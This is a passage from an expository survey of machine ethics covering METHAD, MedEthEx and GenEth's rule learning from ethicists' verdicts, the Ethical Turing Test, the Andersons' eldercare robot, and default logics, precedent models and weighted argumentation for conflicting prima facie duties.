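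A broader worry is that clinical ethicists do more than produce verdicts. Much of the ethical work comes before anyone can fill in METHAD's form. The user must first decide how capable the patient is and whether an old directive covers the present situation, and families and doctors who call in an ethicist are often arguing about these questions. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that some of the parameters are open to interpretation and that the people who supply them can introduce bias. The form also covers only whether to carry out or continue a treatment, and they note that people consult clinical ethicists about many other questions.

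The discussion itself may matter too. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which people cared as much about the fairness of a procedure as about its outcome, whether or not they agreed with the result. A family that has been heard may accept a decision that it would resent from a machine. Meier and colleagues tried to address this concern by choosing a network with readable node labels, links that users can change, and an output close to 0.5 in borderline cases. They concede that it will still be more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

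Their defence is therefore modest. They do not intend METHAD to run unsupervised, and they suggest using it to train students or to give patients and relatives informal guidance on matters too minor for a committee. But they think programs may one day replace human judgement in some settings, such as an emergency that calls for more decisions than people could make in the time available.

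## Learning a priority rule from ethicists' verdicts

Unlike METHAD, which adds up weighted scores, MedEthEx only compares scores. Anderson and colleagues scored both acts on each duty and took the differences. They then found a rule that fits the ethicists' verdicts using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. The finished rule must be complete, covering every positive example, and consistent, covering no negative example.

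In MedEthEx, a positive example is a pair of acts with the one the ethicists prefer listed first. Swapping the two acts gives a negative example, so the four training cases provide eight examples. The program learns from these examples when the first act of a pair is preferable to the second. Anderson and colleagues chose the method partly because they did not know what structure the relation between duties has. They left open, for instance, whether it is transitive, meaning that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C.

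### Raising the lower bounds

*GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson's paper on MedEthEx's successor, explains the learning method with a single duty. An act can satisfy the duty (1), violate it (−1) or not involve it (0), so the duty differential between two acts runs from −2 to 2. The program starts with the most general rule possible, that the first act is preferable if the differential is at least −2. That condition always holds, so every act counts as preferable to every other.

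If the ethicists prefer an act that satisfies the duty to one that violates it, the positive example has a differential of 2 and its reverse, the negative example, has −2. The program raises the lower bound by one step, to −1. The rule now excludes the negative example and still covers the positive one, so the program stops.

The program could have required a differential of exactly 2, but that rule would be useless for new cases. The looser bound gives the right answer when the differential is 1, but a wrong answer when two acts satisfy the duty equally, because the differential is then 0 and each act counts as preferable to the other. If an ethicist enters such a tie as a negative example, the program raises the bound to 1. Anderson and Anderson therefore describe the rule's verdicts on untested cases as provisional.

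When there are several duties, each has its own lower bound, and the first act must meet all of them. Sometimes raising the bounds far enough to exclude the negative examples also excludes a positive one. The program then adds a second set of bounds, again starting from the lowest values, and raises them until the new set covers at least one of the missing positive examples and no negative ones. Each set of bounds is called a clause. The program adds clauses until together they cover every positive example. In symbols, the first act is preferable if

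(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*₁ₙ) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*ₘ₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₘₙ),

where Δ*d*ᵢ is the differential on duty *i*, and *v*ⱼᵢ is the lower bound for that duty in clause *j*. Meeting any one clause is enough.

### MedEthEx's four clauses

MedEthEx learned four clauses from its four training cases. "Any" in the table means the program left the bound at −4, the lowest possible value.

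| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

An autonomy differential of 3 occurs only when the worker accepts a fully autonomous refusal, so under the first clause she should accept such a refusal whatever the medical stakes. Fixed weights could not accommodate this verdict. Under the second clause, she should also accept a refusal that is not fully autonomous if no harm and at most a small benefit is at stake. The other two clauses cover trying again, which has an autonomy differential of −3 if the refusal is fully autonomous and −2 if it isn't. Their bound of −2 therefore limits them to refusals that are not fully autonomous. Together, the clauses amount to the rule in the previous section, that the worker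 should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if any harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake.

Of the 14 cases outside the training set, the first clause covers eight, the second covers one and the third covers five. The fourth is needed only for its own training case, the facial surgery.

Anderson and colleagues think the rule supports Ross's view that non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, since any harm justifies a challenge but a loss of benefit must be large. The four verdicts do not show this, because none of the training cases involves harm without a loss of benefit. All four also fit a rule that treats the two duties equally, under which the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the levels of harm and lost benefit add up to at least 2. This rule differs from MedEthEx's in only one of the 18 cases, where a slight harm and no benefit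 is at stake. MedEthEx recommends trying again in that case because no negative example forced the program to raise the beneficence bound in the third clause. The extra weight on harm therefore comes from the way the program generalises, and only an ethicist's verdict on the missing case could confirm it.

### How GenEth finds the duties

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that works these out with an ethicist. The program starts with a dilemma, two possible acts and no duties. For each case, the ethicist enters the morally relevant features (such as harm or benefit), the degree to which an act has each one, and which act is right.

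GenEth infers the duties from these entries. It infers a duty to maximise a feature if the right act has it or the wrong act lacks it, and a duty to minimise the feature if the right act lacks it or the wrong act has it. The ethicist must confirm each duty.

In Anderson and Anderson's example, a patient refuses to take a medication when a machine reminds him, and the machine can either notify an overseer or not. In the first case, the patient will suffer harm without the medication, and the ethicist judges that the machine should notify the overseer. Because not notifying involves harm, GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm.

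In the second case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the machine should not notify. The right act lacks a benefit, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. But now the right act does no better than the wrong one on any duty, which GenEth does not allow. A finer scale for benefit would not help, so the program requests another feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy, then scores the first case for it too.

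The third case is like the second, except that the medication would make debilitating symptoms vanish. This time the machine should notify. The two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist can resolve it by changing a verdict, adding a feature or using finer degrees. Here the ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to 2, so that a large benefit scores 2 and a small one scores 1. GenEth's rule then gives the same answers as MedEthEx's. Anderson and Anderson count this as a validation, since GenEth had to find the duties as well as the rule.

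In the fourth case, the benefit is small, but the patient does not respond to the machine at all, so the machine should notify. This verdict again contradicts the second case. Finer degrees of benefit or autonomy would not distinguish the two cases, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction with the patient.

The method assumes that two cases with the same morally relevant features, to the same degrees, must have the same right answer. Few ethicists would dispute this. So if two verdicts conflict, either one of them is wrong or the description has left something out. GenEth can detect the conflict, but the ethicist has to decide which. An ethicist who doesn't want to give up a verdict can always add a feature instead. Someone who thought that doctors should respect refusals from patients of one race but not another could make those verdicts consistent by entering race as a feature.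 GenEth also fixes the direction of each feature for the whole dilemma, so benefit, for example, always counts in an act's favour, and particularists would object to that.

### Six driving cases

The main example in Anderson and Anderson's 2014 paper is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The car's five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The table gives the duty differentials for the right act in each of the six training cases.

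| Situation | Right act | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object ahead, driver moves into a clear lane | leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Hay bale ahead, vehicle close behind, driver brakes | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
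| Driver far above the speed limit for no clear reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Person ahead, driver has not begun to brake | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first case, the rule has a single condition, an autonomy differential of at least −1. The second case breaks this rule because the right act overrides the driver. GenEth adds a lane bound to the first clause, and creates a second clause that requires only a lane differential of at least 1. The third case introduces speed and harm, but the existing rule already answers it correctly. The rule keeps changing in this way until, after all six cases, one act is preferable to another if any of these is true:

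- its lane differential is at least 1;
- its collision differential is at least 1;
- its harm differential is at least 1;
- its speed differential is at least 1 and its harm differential at least −1;
- its lane, autonomy, speed and harm differentials are all at least −1.

Under the rule, as Anderson and Anderson summarise it, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

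The rule depends heavily on which cases the program has seen. After four cases, the rule treated an act as preferable if its lane or collision differential was at least 1, or if its lane and autonomy differentials were at least −1 and its harm differential at least −3. In the sixth case, leaving the driver in control has a lane differential of 0, an autonomy differential of 2 and a harm differential of −2. These values meet the second condition, so the four-case rule would have let the driver continue towards the person in the road.

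The final rule also goes beyond its evidence. The speed clause needs a differential of only 1, but the driver in the fifth case was far above the speed limit, with a differential of 4. If mild speeding scores half that, the rule requires the car to take control from a driver slightly above the limit.

### When two clauses disagree

The rule fits its six training cases perfectly, but it can contradict itself on a new one. Suppose a driver is staying in lane and about to hit an object, and the car could take control and steer around it into the next lane, which is clear. Taking control scores 1 for collision, −1 for lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1, 1 and 1. The collision differential for taking control is 2, so the collision clause makes it preferable to leaving the driver in control. But the lane differential for leaving the driver in control is also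 2, so the lane clause makes that preferable to taking control.

Anderson and Anderson do not discuss this case, but they accept that a rule drawn from so few examples will not cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine it. An ethicist could refine the rule here by entering the case with taking control as the right act. Leaving the driver in control would then become a negative example, which GenEth must exclude. The lane clause and the last clause both cover this example, so GenEth can exclude it by adding a collision bound of −1 to each. The new rule still answers the original six cases correctly. GenEth also suggests cases that involve combinations of duties missing from the rule, so it might lead an ethicist to this one.

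Each repair fixes only one kind of conflict, however. The amended lane clause still has no bound on harm, so it would make staying in lane preferable to swerving even if that injured someone, while the harm clause would still make swerving preferable. Under the published clauses, each act is preferable to the other in 12,995 of the 18,225 combinations of differentials possible on the scales used in the six cases, or about 71%. The six cases therefore settle very little, although the 71% is not an error rate, since many of these combinations would never occur on a road and in some the acts are so similar that a tie is reasonable.

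One possible defence is that two acts are tied when each is preferable to the other, since Anderson and Anderson allow for acts of equal preference. The car could then either hit the object or avoid it, which few people would accept. This reading also doesn't save their claim that the rule gives a transitive relation, which a machine needs to sort more than two acts.

To see why, suppose the car can brake in its lane, the driver can brake in the same lane, or the car can steer into the next lane. Either kind of braking scores 0 for preventing a collision because it might not stop the car in time, and steering scores 1. The car's braking is preferable to steering because it keeps the car in its lane. Steering is preferable to the driver's braking because it prevents a collision. But the car's braking is not preferable to the driver's braking, since it overrides the driver and gains nothing.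 A sorting program that uses a relation like this can put different acts first depending on the order in which it receives them.

MedEthEx's rule has the same weakness. It doesn't appear in the 18 cases because, in all of them, harm and lost benefit are reasons to try again. If a treatment prevented some harm but greatly reduced the patient's quality of life, and the refusal was not fully autonomous, the third clause would favour trying again and the fourth would favour accepting the refusal.

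### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging whether a machine is intelligent by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson note that this avoided disputes about how to define intelligence, and they propose an Ethical Turing Test to avoid similar disputes about defining "ethical". An ethicist and a machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, though Anderson and Anderson do not say how many count as significant.

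The test Anderson and Anderson gave to five ethicists had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's rules in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One agreed on all 28 questions, two on 25, one on 24 and one on 21. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11. Anderson and Anderson conclude that there is a consensus among these ethicists on all 28 dilemmas.

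The result is weaker than it looks, because 17 of the 28 questions were training cases, which the rules answer correctly by construction. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the verdicts used in training, but not that the rules work on new cases. Only 11 questions were new, and only two of these were about driving. One concerned a driver slightly exceeding the speed limit, and the other repeated the hay bale case without the vehicle close behind.

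The ethicist who agreed every time was the project's own ethicist. Without that person, the figure falls to 95 of 112, or 85%, which is still well above the 50% expected from guessing between two acts.

The claim about majorities is weakened more. There were 17 disagreements on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions must have had two disagreements and five had one. On the six with two, the four outside ethicists were evenly split, and the project's ethicist provided the majority.

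Anderson and Anderson think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. That would probably raise the score, but it would also make the test easier. The system works from features and scores that a person has already supplied, but an ethicist reading a description has to notice what matters, and the reworded questions would leave less to notice.

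### Objections to moral Turing tests

A common objection to such tests is that a machine can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Anderson and Anderson can reply that people can inspect their system's rules as well as its answers. The system can identify the clause that produced a verdict and the training cases that led to the clause. The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason and partly because it can learn from few examples. Support vector machines, a statistical method, can also learn complicated relations, but their models are very hard to explain.

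A readable reason may still differ from the ethicist's. GenEth links the hay bale case to the collision clause, although taking control scores only one point better on collision but four points better on harm. An ethicist would surely mention first that the vehicle behind might injure the driver. The harm clause also applies, but one clause is enough to cover a case, and the rule does not record which reason matters more.

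Another objection is that agreement with ethicists measures conformity, and ethicists can be wrong. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes this point from a utilitarian position. It criticises the Andersons' plans for an eldercare robot for treating experts' intuitions as the standard, and questions whether a program built this way can really discover a principle. The paper wrongly describes the robot as adding up its scores, but its main criticism does not depend on this error.

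The paper proposes an imaginary alternative called HedonMed, which would start with similar judgements but look for acts that produce enough happiness overall. As it gained information, its answers might diverge from the experts', and its designers would not count this as an error. HedonMed could fail an Ethical Turing Test because it had improved on the ethicists. But the paper accepts that doctors would stop using a machine whose advice differed drastically from expert opinion.

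In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), Anderson and Anderson reply to doubts about consensus by saying that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently disagree. They expect agreement in many areas where people will use such machines, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat one another. They add that ethicists mostly discuss the hard cases, which hides how much ethicists agree on.

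This is a reasonable limit, but it excludes some of the Andersons' own work. The most contested questions in their test were about refusals of treatment, the subject of MedEthEx, and they concede that a system is less likely to work in such a sensitive area. Chen, Arkin and colleagues respond to disagreement differently. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, they propose a robot that draws on cases from several ethical frameworks, because there is no agreement on which moral theory is correct.

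A test with set questions also leaves out much of what ethicists do. In The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar*, the writer gives an AI program a case about a patient who refused a beneficial, low-risk treatment. Within seconds, the program explained which principles were in conflict and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was able to decide. The writer considers solving such cases often secondary and would instead test whether an AI system can see the world as needing revision. The Ethical Turing Test cannot measure this because the people who set the questions have already decided what the problem is and which acts are possible.

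Another problem with tests that ask people to tell a machine from a human is that a machine could fail by reasoning too well. The blog Ethical Psychology summarises an experiment in which participants rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4, a language model, as better than that of humans. When asked which answers came from a computer, they did better than chance, possibly because the computer's answers were better. The Andersons' test avoids this problem because it compares only the answers.

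### The eldercare robot

The Andersons also used a learned rule to control a robot. Their first version ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and reminded a patient to take medication. They believe it was the first robot to choose its acts by an ethical principle. An overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the number of hours before that harm would occur, and similar figures for the benefit. The robot used these to adjust its duty scores as time passed, so an act that was wrong at first could become right a few hours later.

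They imagine how a later robot might behave in a care home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medication that would make him more comfortable. The robot accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later he ignores a second reminder. By then he will soon be in considerable pain without the medication, so the robot informs a nurse.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical robot for this kind of work. According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018), the robot has seven duties, six possible acts and ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A program derived a decision tree from examples provided by the project's ethicist, and the tree converts the perceptions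 into a score for each act on each duty. The robot then sorts the acts by its learned rule and performs the top one.

The slides for Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017) include the scores for one situation. Every act scores 0 on the three duties that the table leaves out.

| Act | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
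|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule selects reminding the patient. Adding up the scores would leave charging, reminding and seeking a task tied at −1. The rule must therefore treat honouring a commitment as more important here than staying charged or doing some good elsewhere. A designer could get the same result by giving commitments a higher weight, so this situation alone does not show that the robot needs a rule instead of weights.

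Although the rule is readable, Liao and colleagues state that this version of the robot cannot explain why it takes an action, because much of its knowledge is implicit in the decision tree, the clauses and the training cases. They propose writing this knowledge out as formal arguments. The decision tree matters as much as the rule, since it determines, for example, how seriously a warning violates a patient's autonomy. The ethicist's examples settle that question before the rule compares the acts.

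## Logics in which one reason can defeat another

The formal arguments that Liao and colleagues want to add to the eldercare robot come from a branch of logic that studies how reasons defeat one another. Logicians in this field write each duty as a rule that another rule can defeat, and define exactly when that happens, instead of giving duties scores. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, but its standard version cannot describe a conflict of duties.

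### Why standard deontic logic rules out conflict

Deontic logicians write O*A* for "it is obligatory that *A*". In standard deontic logic, O*A* is true if *A* holds in every ideal world. An ideal world is a way things could go in which people do everything they ought to do. There is always at least one ideal world, and *A* cannot be both true and false in it. So if *A* is obligatory, not-*A* isn't.

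In Ross's example, a man at the scene of an accident has a duty to keep an appointment and a duty to help, and helping means missing the appointment. If O represents both duties, he is obliged to keep the appointment and obliged not to, which is inconsistent in the logic. O could instead represent only his all-things-considered duty, since there is only one. The logic can then express that he ought to help, but not that his promise still gives him a reason to keep the appointment.

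Simply dropping the ban on conflict makes things worse, because one conflict then makes every act obligatory. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) explain that a logic for conflicting obligations must also avoid this "deontic explosion". Standard deontic logic lets us join two obligations into one, and it makes whatever an obligation entails obligatory too. From O*A* and O(not-*A*) we get O(*A* and not-*A*), and since a contradiction entails everything, we get O*B* for any *B*.

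An obvious repair is to join obligations only when they are consistent with each other. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, show that this isn't enough:

1. You ought to meet Sam for a drink.
2. You ought not to meet Sam for a drink.
3. You ought to meet Sam for a drink or throw him into a canal. (This follows from 1, because meeting him entails doing one or the other.)
4. You ought to meet Sam for a drink or throw him into a canal, and also not meet him for a drink. (This joins 2 and 3, which are consistent.)
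5. You ought to throw Sam into a canal. (This follows from 4.)

Both kinds of step are hard to give up. If drivers ought to stay below 50 miles per hour, they also ought to stay below 100. If the law requires Smith to join the army or do alternative service, and her religion requires her not to join the army, then she ought to do alternative service.

Many logicians conclude that obligations never really conflict. Nair and Horty point out that reasons can conflict, because a reason can support an act without guaranteeing that it is the right one. The same is true of prima facie duties, so adding a new symbol for them while keeping the old rules would bring back the problem in the canal example.

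### Early logics of prima facie duty

Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer worked with conditional obligations in the 1980s and early 1990s. "Given that he promised, he ought to keep the appointment" can be true together with "given that he promised and people are hurt, he ought not to keep it". An extra condition can reverse an obligation without making the original statement false. This is close to Ross's definition of a prima facie duty, which is also conditional.

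Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac, in *Prima Facie Obligation* (1996), used a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. We infer from the man's promise that he ought to keep it, and withdraw that conclusion if something interferes. In such logics, a more specific rule usually defeats a more general one, so a rule about promises made under threat defeats the rule about promises. But an accident is not a special kind of promise, so specificity can settle the man's conflict only if someone writes a further rule for promises combined with accidents, and there are a great many such combinations.

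### Horty's default logic

The philosopher John Horty ranks the rules directly. His book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) adapts a logic that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default, written *X* → *Y*, is a rule that supports *Y* when *X* holds, unless something defeats it. A theory consists of facts, defaults and an ordering that gives some defaults priority over others.

Nair and Horty describe a case much like Ross's. You have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. The facts are that you promised, that Max is drowning, and that you cannot both meet Emma and rescue Max. There are two defaults, and *Rescue* has priority over *Promise*:

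- *Promise*: you promised to meet Emma → you meet Emma
- *Rescue*: Max is drowning → you rescue Max

A scenario is any set of defaults that someone might act on, so here there are four: neither default, *Promise* alone, *Rescue* alone, or both. The definitions in Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, pick out the right one. Take the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario. A default is then:

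- triggered if its premise follows from them;
- conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them;
- defeated if some stronger triggered default supports a contrary conclusion.

A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is stable if it contains all the defaults that are binding in it and no others. (In the lunch example, the two conclusions are contrary only because of the fact that you cannot do both, so the test for defeat has to take the facts into account.)

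| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | both | neither | *Promise* | *Rescue* | no |
| *Promise* | both | *Rescue* | *Promise* | neither | no |
| *Rescue* | both | *Promise* | *Promise* | *Rescue* | yes |
| Both | both | both | *Promise* | neither | no |

The only stable scenario is the one containing just *Rescue*, so you ought to rescue Max. Stability isn't always sufficient, because a default *A* → *A* could support itself. Horty therefore also requires the chain of support to start from the facts, and he calls a scenario that meets both conditions *proper*.

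In the proper scenario, *Promise* is defeated but still triggered. Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered default, so, as Ross wanted, your promise remains a reason to meet Emma even though you ought not to.

Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise for good reason must still make up for it. Suppose we add a third default, *Apology*: you promised to meet Emma and you don't meet her → you apologise. Rescuing Max means missing lunch, so *Apology* is triggered, and the only proper scenario now contains *Rescue* and *Apology*. A program that scores duties could keep a list of overridden duties, but it would need an extra mechanism to work out what follows when a duty is overridden. In default logic, another default is enough, though someone still has to think of it and write it down.

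When neither of two conflicting defaults has priority, there can be two proper scenarios. Nair and Horty imagine that you have promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins. One option is to conclude that you ought to dine with the first twin and that you ought to dine with the second, but not that you ought to do both. A more cautious option is to accept only what every proper scenario supports, which is that you ought to dine with one twin or the other.

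Neither option leads to throwing Sam into a canal, because inferences stay within a single scenario and no proper scenario includes both meeting Sam and not meeting him. Smith's two duties are compatible, so they belong to the same scenario, and it still follows that she ought to do alternative service.

### Arguing about which reason is stronger

So far the priority of *Rescue* is just something we told the program. Horty also lets defaults have conclusions about the priority of other defaults, so that a program can reason about which duty matters more. Suppose Emma insists that a promise is a promise. We can remove the fixed ranking and add three defaults:

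- *Life*: a life is at stake → *Rescue* has priority over *Promise*
- *Word*: you gave your word → *Promise* has priority over *Rescue*
- *Trivial*: it was only lunch → *Life* has priority over *Word*

Nothing opposes *Trivial*, so it is binding and *Life* has priority over *Word*. *Word* is therefore defeated, *Life* is binding, and *Rescue* has priority over *Promise*. The only proper scenario contains *Trivial*, *Life* and *Rescue*.

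Horty uses priorities to work out priorities, and he avoids circularity by testing each scenario as a whole. He derives an ordering from the scenario's own conclusions, then checks whether the scenario is proper under that ordering.

Ross left people to compare duties by perception, and this method lets them state some of what they perceive. Emma can see which argument defeated hers and try to answer it. But the arguments have to stop somewhere, and here they stop at *Trivial*, which we added without giving a reason.

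### Excluding a reason

Sometimes we set a reason aside without weighing it against other reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of Colin, who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers an excellent education, but Colin worries that his decision might undermine public education. He has also promised his wife that, in decisions about their son's education, he will consider only the son's interests. Raz called the promise an exclusionary reason because it is a reason to disregard certain other reasons, such as his worry about public education, and not a reason for or against the school.

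Horty represents this with one new predicate, "Out", and one change to the definitions: a default that is out cannot be triggered. Colin's case then has three defaults:

- *Education*: the school is good → send him
- *Public*: it would undermine public education → don't send him
- *Vow*: *Public* does not concern the son's welfare → *Public* is out

The proper scenario contains *Education* and *Vow*, so Colin should send his son to the school. The result would be the same even if *Public* had priority over *Education*. If Colin's wife released him from the promise, we could add a default that excludes *Vow*, and *Public* would count again at full strength. Horty also uses exclusion in his reply to the particularists' argument from holism.

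Several philosophers think that excluding a reason is the same as reducing its weight to zero. Horty once had a similar theory, in which a reason is excluded when its priority falls below some threshold. He now rejects it because of an example in which a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. It seems the soldier should obey the captain. But the threshold theory also excludes any reason weaker than an excluded one, so it would exclude the captain's order along with the major's.

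The example is a weaker objection to weights than to thresholds. Someone who prefers weights can reply that the colonel reduced the weight of the major's order but not the captain's. That gives the right answer, but the program must then store the original weight of the major's order in case a general cancels the colonel's instruction.

In other cases, excluding a strong reason should exclude weaker ones. Suppose one mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable colleague claims to have disproved it, and a third, more reliable still, says the second is too unreliable to trust. We should then ignore the first mathematician as well. Horty handles this by adding an extra rule to the facts. The two examples have the same formal structure, so the user has to know when to add the rule.

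The user also has to decide whether a weak reason can exclude a strong one. Nair and Horty report that John Pollock, who developed a rival theory of defeasible reasoning, thought it never can. Horty allows it in general, but soldiers shouldn't ignore a colonel because a captain told them to. For such cases, Horty tentatively suggests writing protection from exclusion into the stronger default.

Exclusion could also explain MedEthEx's antibiotic case, where a patient's fully autonomous refusal was decisive although his life was at stake. The refusal may stop the medical benefits from counting as reasons to press the patient, rather than outweighing them. The ethicists' verdict fits either explanation, so a program trained only on verdicts could not identify which one they had in mind.

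### Where priorities come from

Nair and Horty list several sources of priority. One is specificity, so what we know about penguins takes precedence over what we know about birds in general. Another is reliability, which is why we believe a meteorologist about the weather before a passer-by. A third is authority, as when national law overrides local law. Finally, we can reason about priorities, as in the argument with Emma.

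Most conflicts between moral duties can't be settled by asking which reason is more specific or more reliable, and no authority has ranked the duties. They then have to be ranked by reasoning, which may sometimes produce no ranking either. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in the Second World War who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying to care for his mother. His reasons seem to come from such different sources that neither is stronger.

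An ordering can leave the student's reasons unranked, which a numerical score cannot do. But it also leaves the promises to the twins unranked, although they are exactly equal. The difference matters because a small extra reason to dine with the first twin would settle that choice, while a small extra reason to stay at home would probably not settle the student's.

A more serious disadvantage of priorities is that they compare reasons one at a time. Nair and Horty describe a man who has been invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. Weighing would add the two reasons together and let them outweigh the inconvenience, but in a priority ordering the inconvenience defeats each reason separately, so he stays at home.

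We can fix this by adding a default for seeing both aunts and ranking it above the inconvenience. But there is no general rule for how the strength of this default depends on the strengths of the two separate reasons. For example, two symptoms might each be a reason to give a certain drug, but together indicate a different disease for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how reasons combine. Adding the strengths always gives an answer, but Kagan's argument is a reason to doubt that the answer is always right.

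### Priorities from past decisions

Common-law courts face the same difficulty. No statute ranks every consideration, and judges settle conflicts one case at a time. Horty's reason model of precedent, which develops an idea of the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, describes how these decisions gradually build a ranking.

The model describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A court decides for one side and gives a reason, which consists of one or more factors favouring that side. The decision establishes that this reason is stronger than any reason the losing side could have given from the factors in that case. Adding factors to the winning reason cannot make it weaker. Later courts may decide either way, as long as they do not reverse an earlier ranking of two reasons.

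For example, suppose a care robot's patient refuses a dose of medicine, and a supervisor has to decide whether the robot should tell a nurse. In the first case, the harm from missing the dose and the patient's pain favour telling, while his clear refusal and his request for privacy favour keeping quiet. Because of the harm, the supervisor decides that the robot should tell the nurse. So harm now outranks refusal and privacy together, and therefore each of them alone.

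In the second case, missing the dose will again cause harm and the patient has again refused clearly. She isn't in pain and hasn't asked for privacy, but she has discussed the risks with her doctor. The supervisor would like the robot to keep quiet, but she can't give the refusal alone as her reason, because that would rank refusal above harm, the reverse of the first decision. She can give the refusal together with the discussion, since nobody has yet compared that combination with harm. If the patient hadn't discussed the risks with her doctor, the robot would have had to tell the nurse.

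Both decisions bind later supervisors. Suppose a third patient will suffer harm, has refused clearly, has asked for privacy and has discussed the risks. Telling the nurse because of the harm would rank harm above the other three factors, which contradicts the second decision, so the robot must not tell the nurse. If this patient were also in pain, the question would be open, because harm and pain together might outrank those three factors even though harm alone does not.

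The stated reason matters as much as the verdict. If the first supervisor had given harm and pain together as her reason, the second would have been free to decide either way, even without the discussion of risks, because her patient was not in pain. GenEth stores features and verdicts but not the ethicist's reason for each verdict, so it can only estimate how far a verdict extends. As a result, its driving rule can rank each of two acts above the other. The reason model rejects any new decision that would introduce a conflict of that kind, but as a result it gives no answer in many cases.

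Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed this method for machines in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). Many people could each decide a few cases as they came up, so nobody would have to write a complete moral code beforehand. Canavotto also spoke on machine ethics and precedent at a seminar on normative reasoning, and Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues wrote the seminar's report. According to the Viennese research funder WWTF, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis aims to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

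The main weakness of the method is that even bad early decisions bind later ones. If the first supervisor had kept quiet out of respect for a clear refusal, everyone after her would have had to respect similar refusals despite similar harm. Real courts can overrule a bad precedent. The reason model can show which past decisions conflict with a new one, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of them to overrule.

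### Weighted arguments

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) reintroduce numerical weights into the logic. They assign the weights to the facts of a case rather than to the principles, so nobody has to declare that autonomy is generally more important than beneficence.

In this system, principles are assumptions that a program can accept or reject. Rules lead from a principle and some facts to an action. An argument attacks a principle if it leads to the opposite of that principle. A set of principles is stable if none of its members attacks another and together they attack every principle outside the set.

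One example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. Beneficence and the risk to her health support giving her the medicine, but doing so goes against autonomy because she has refused. Autonomy and her refusal support withholding it, but that goes against beneficence because of the risk. There are two stable sets, one with beneficence alone and one with autonomy alone, so the logic by itself describes the dilemma but does not resolve it.

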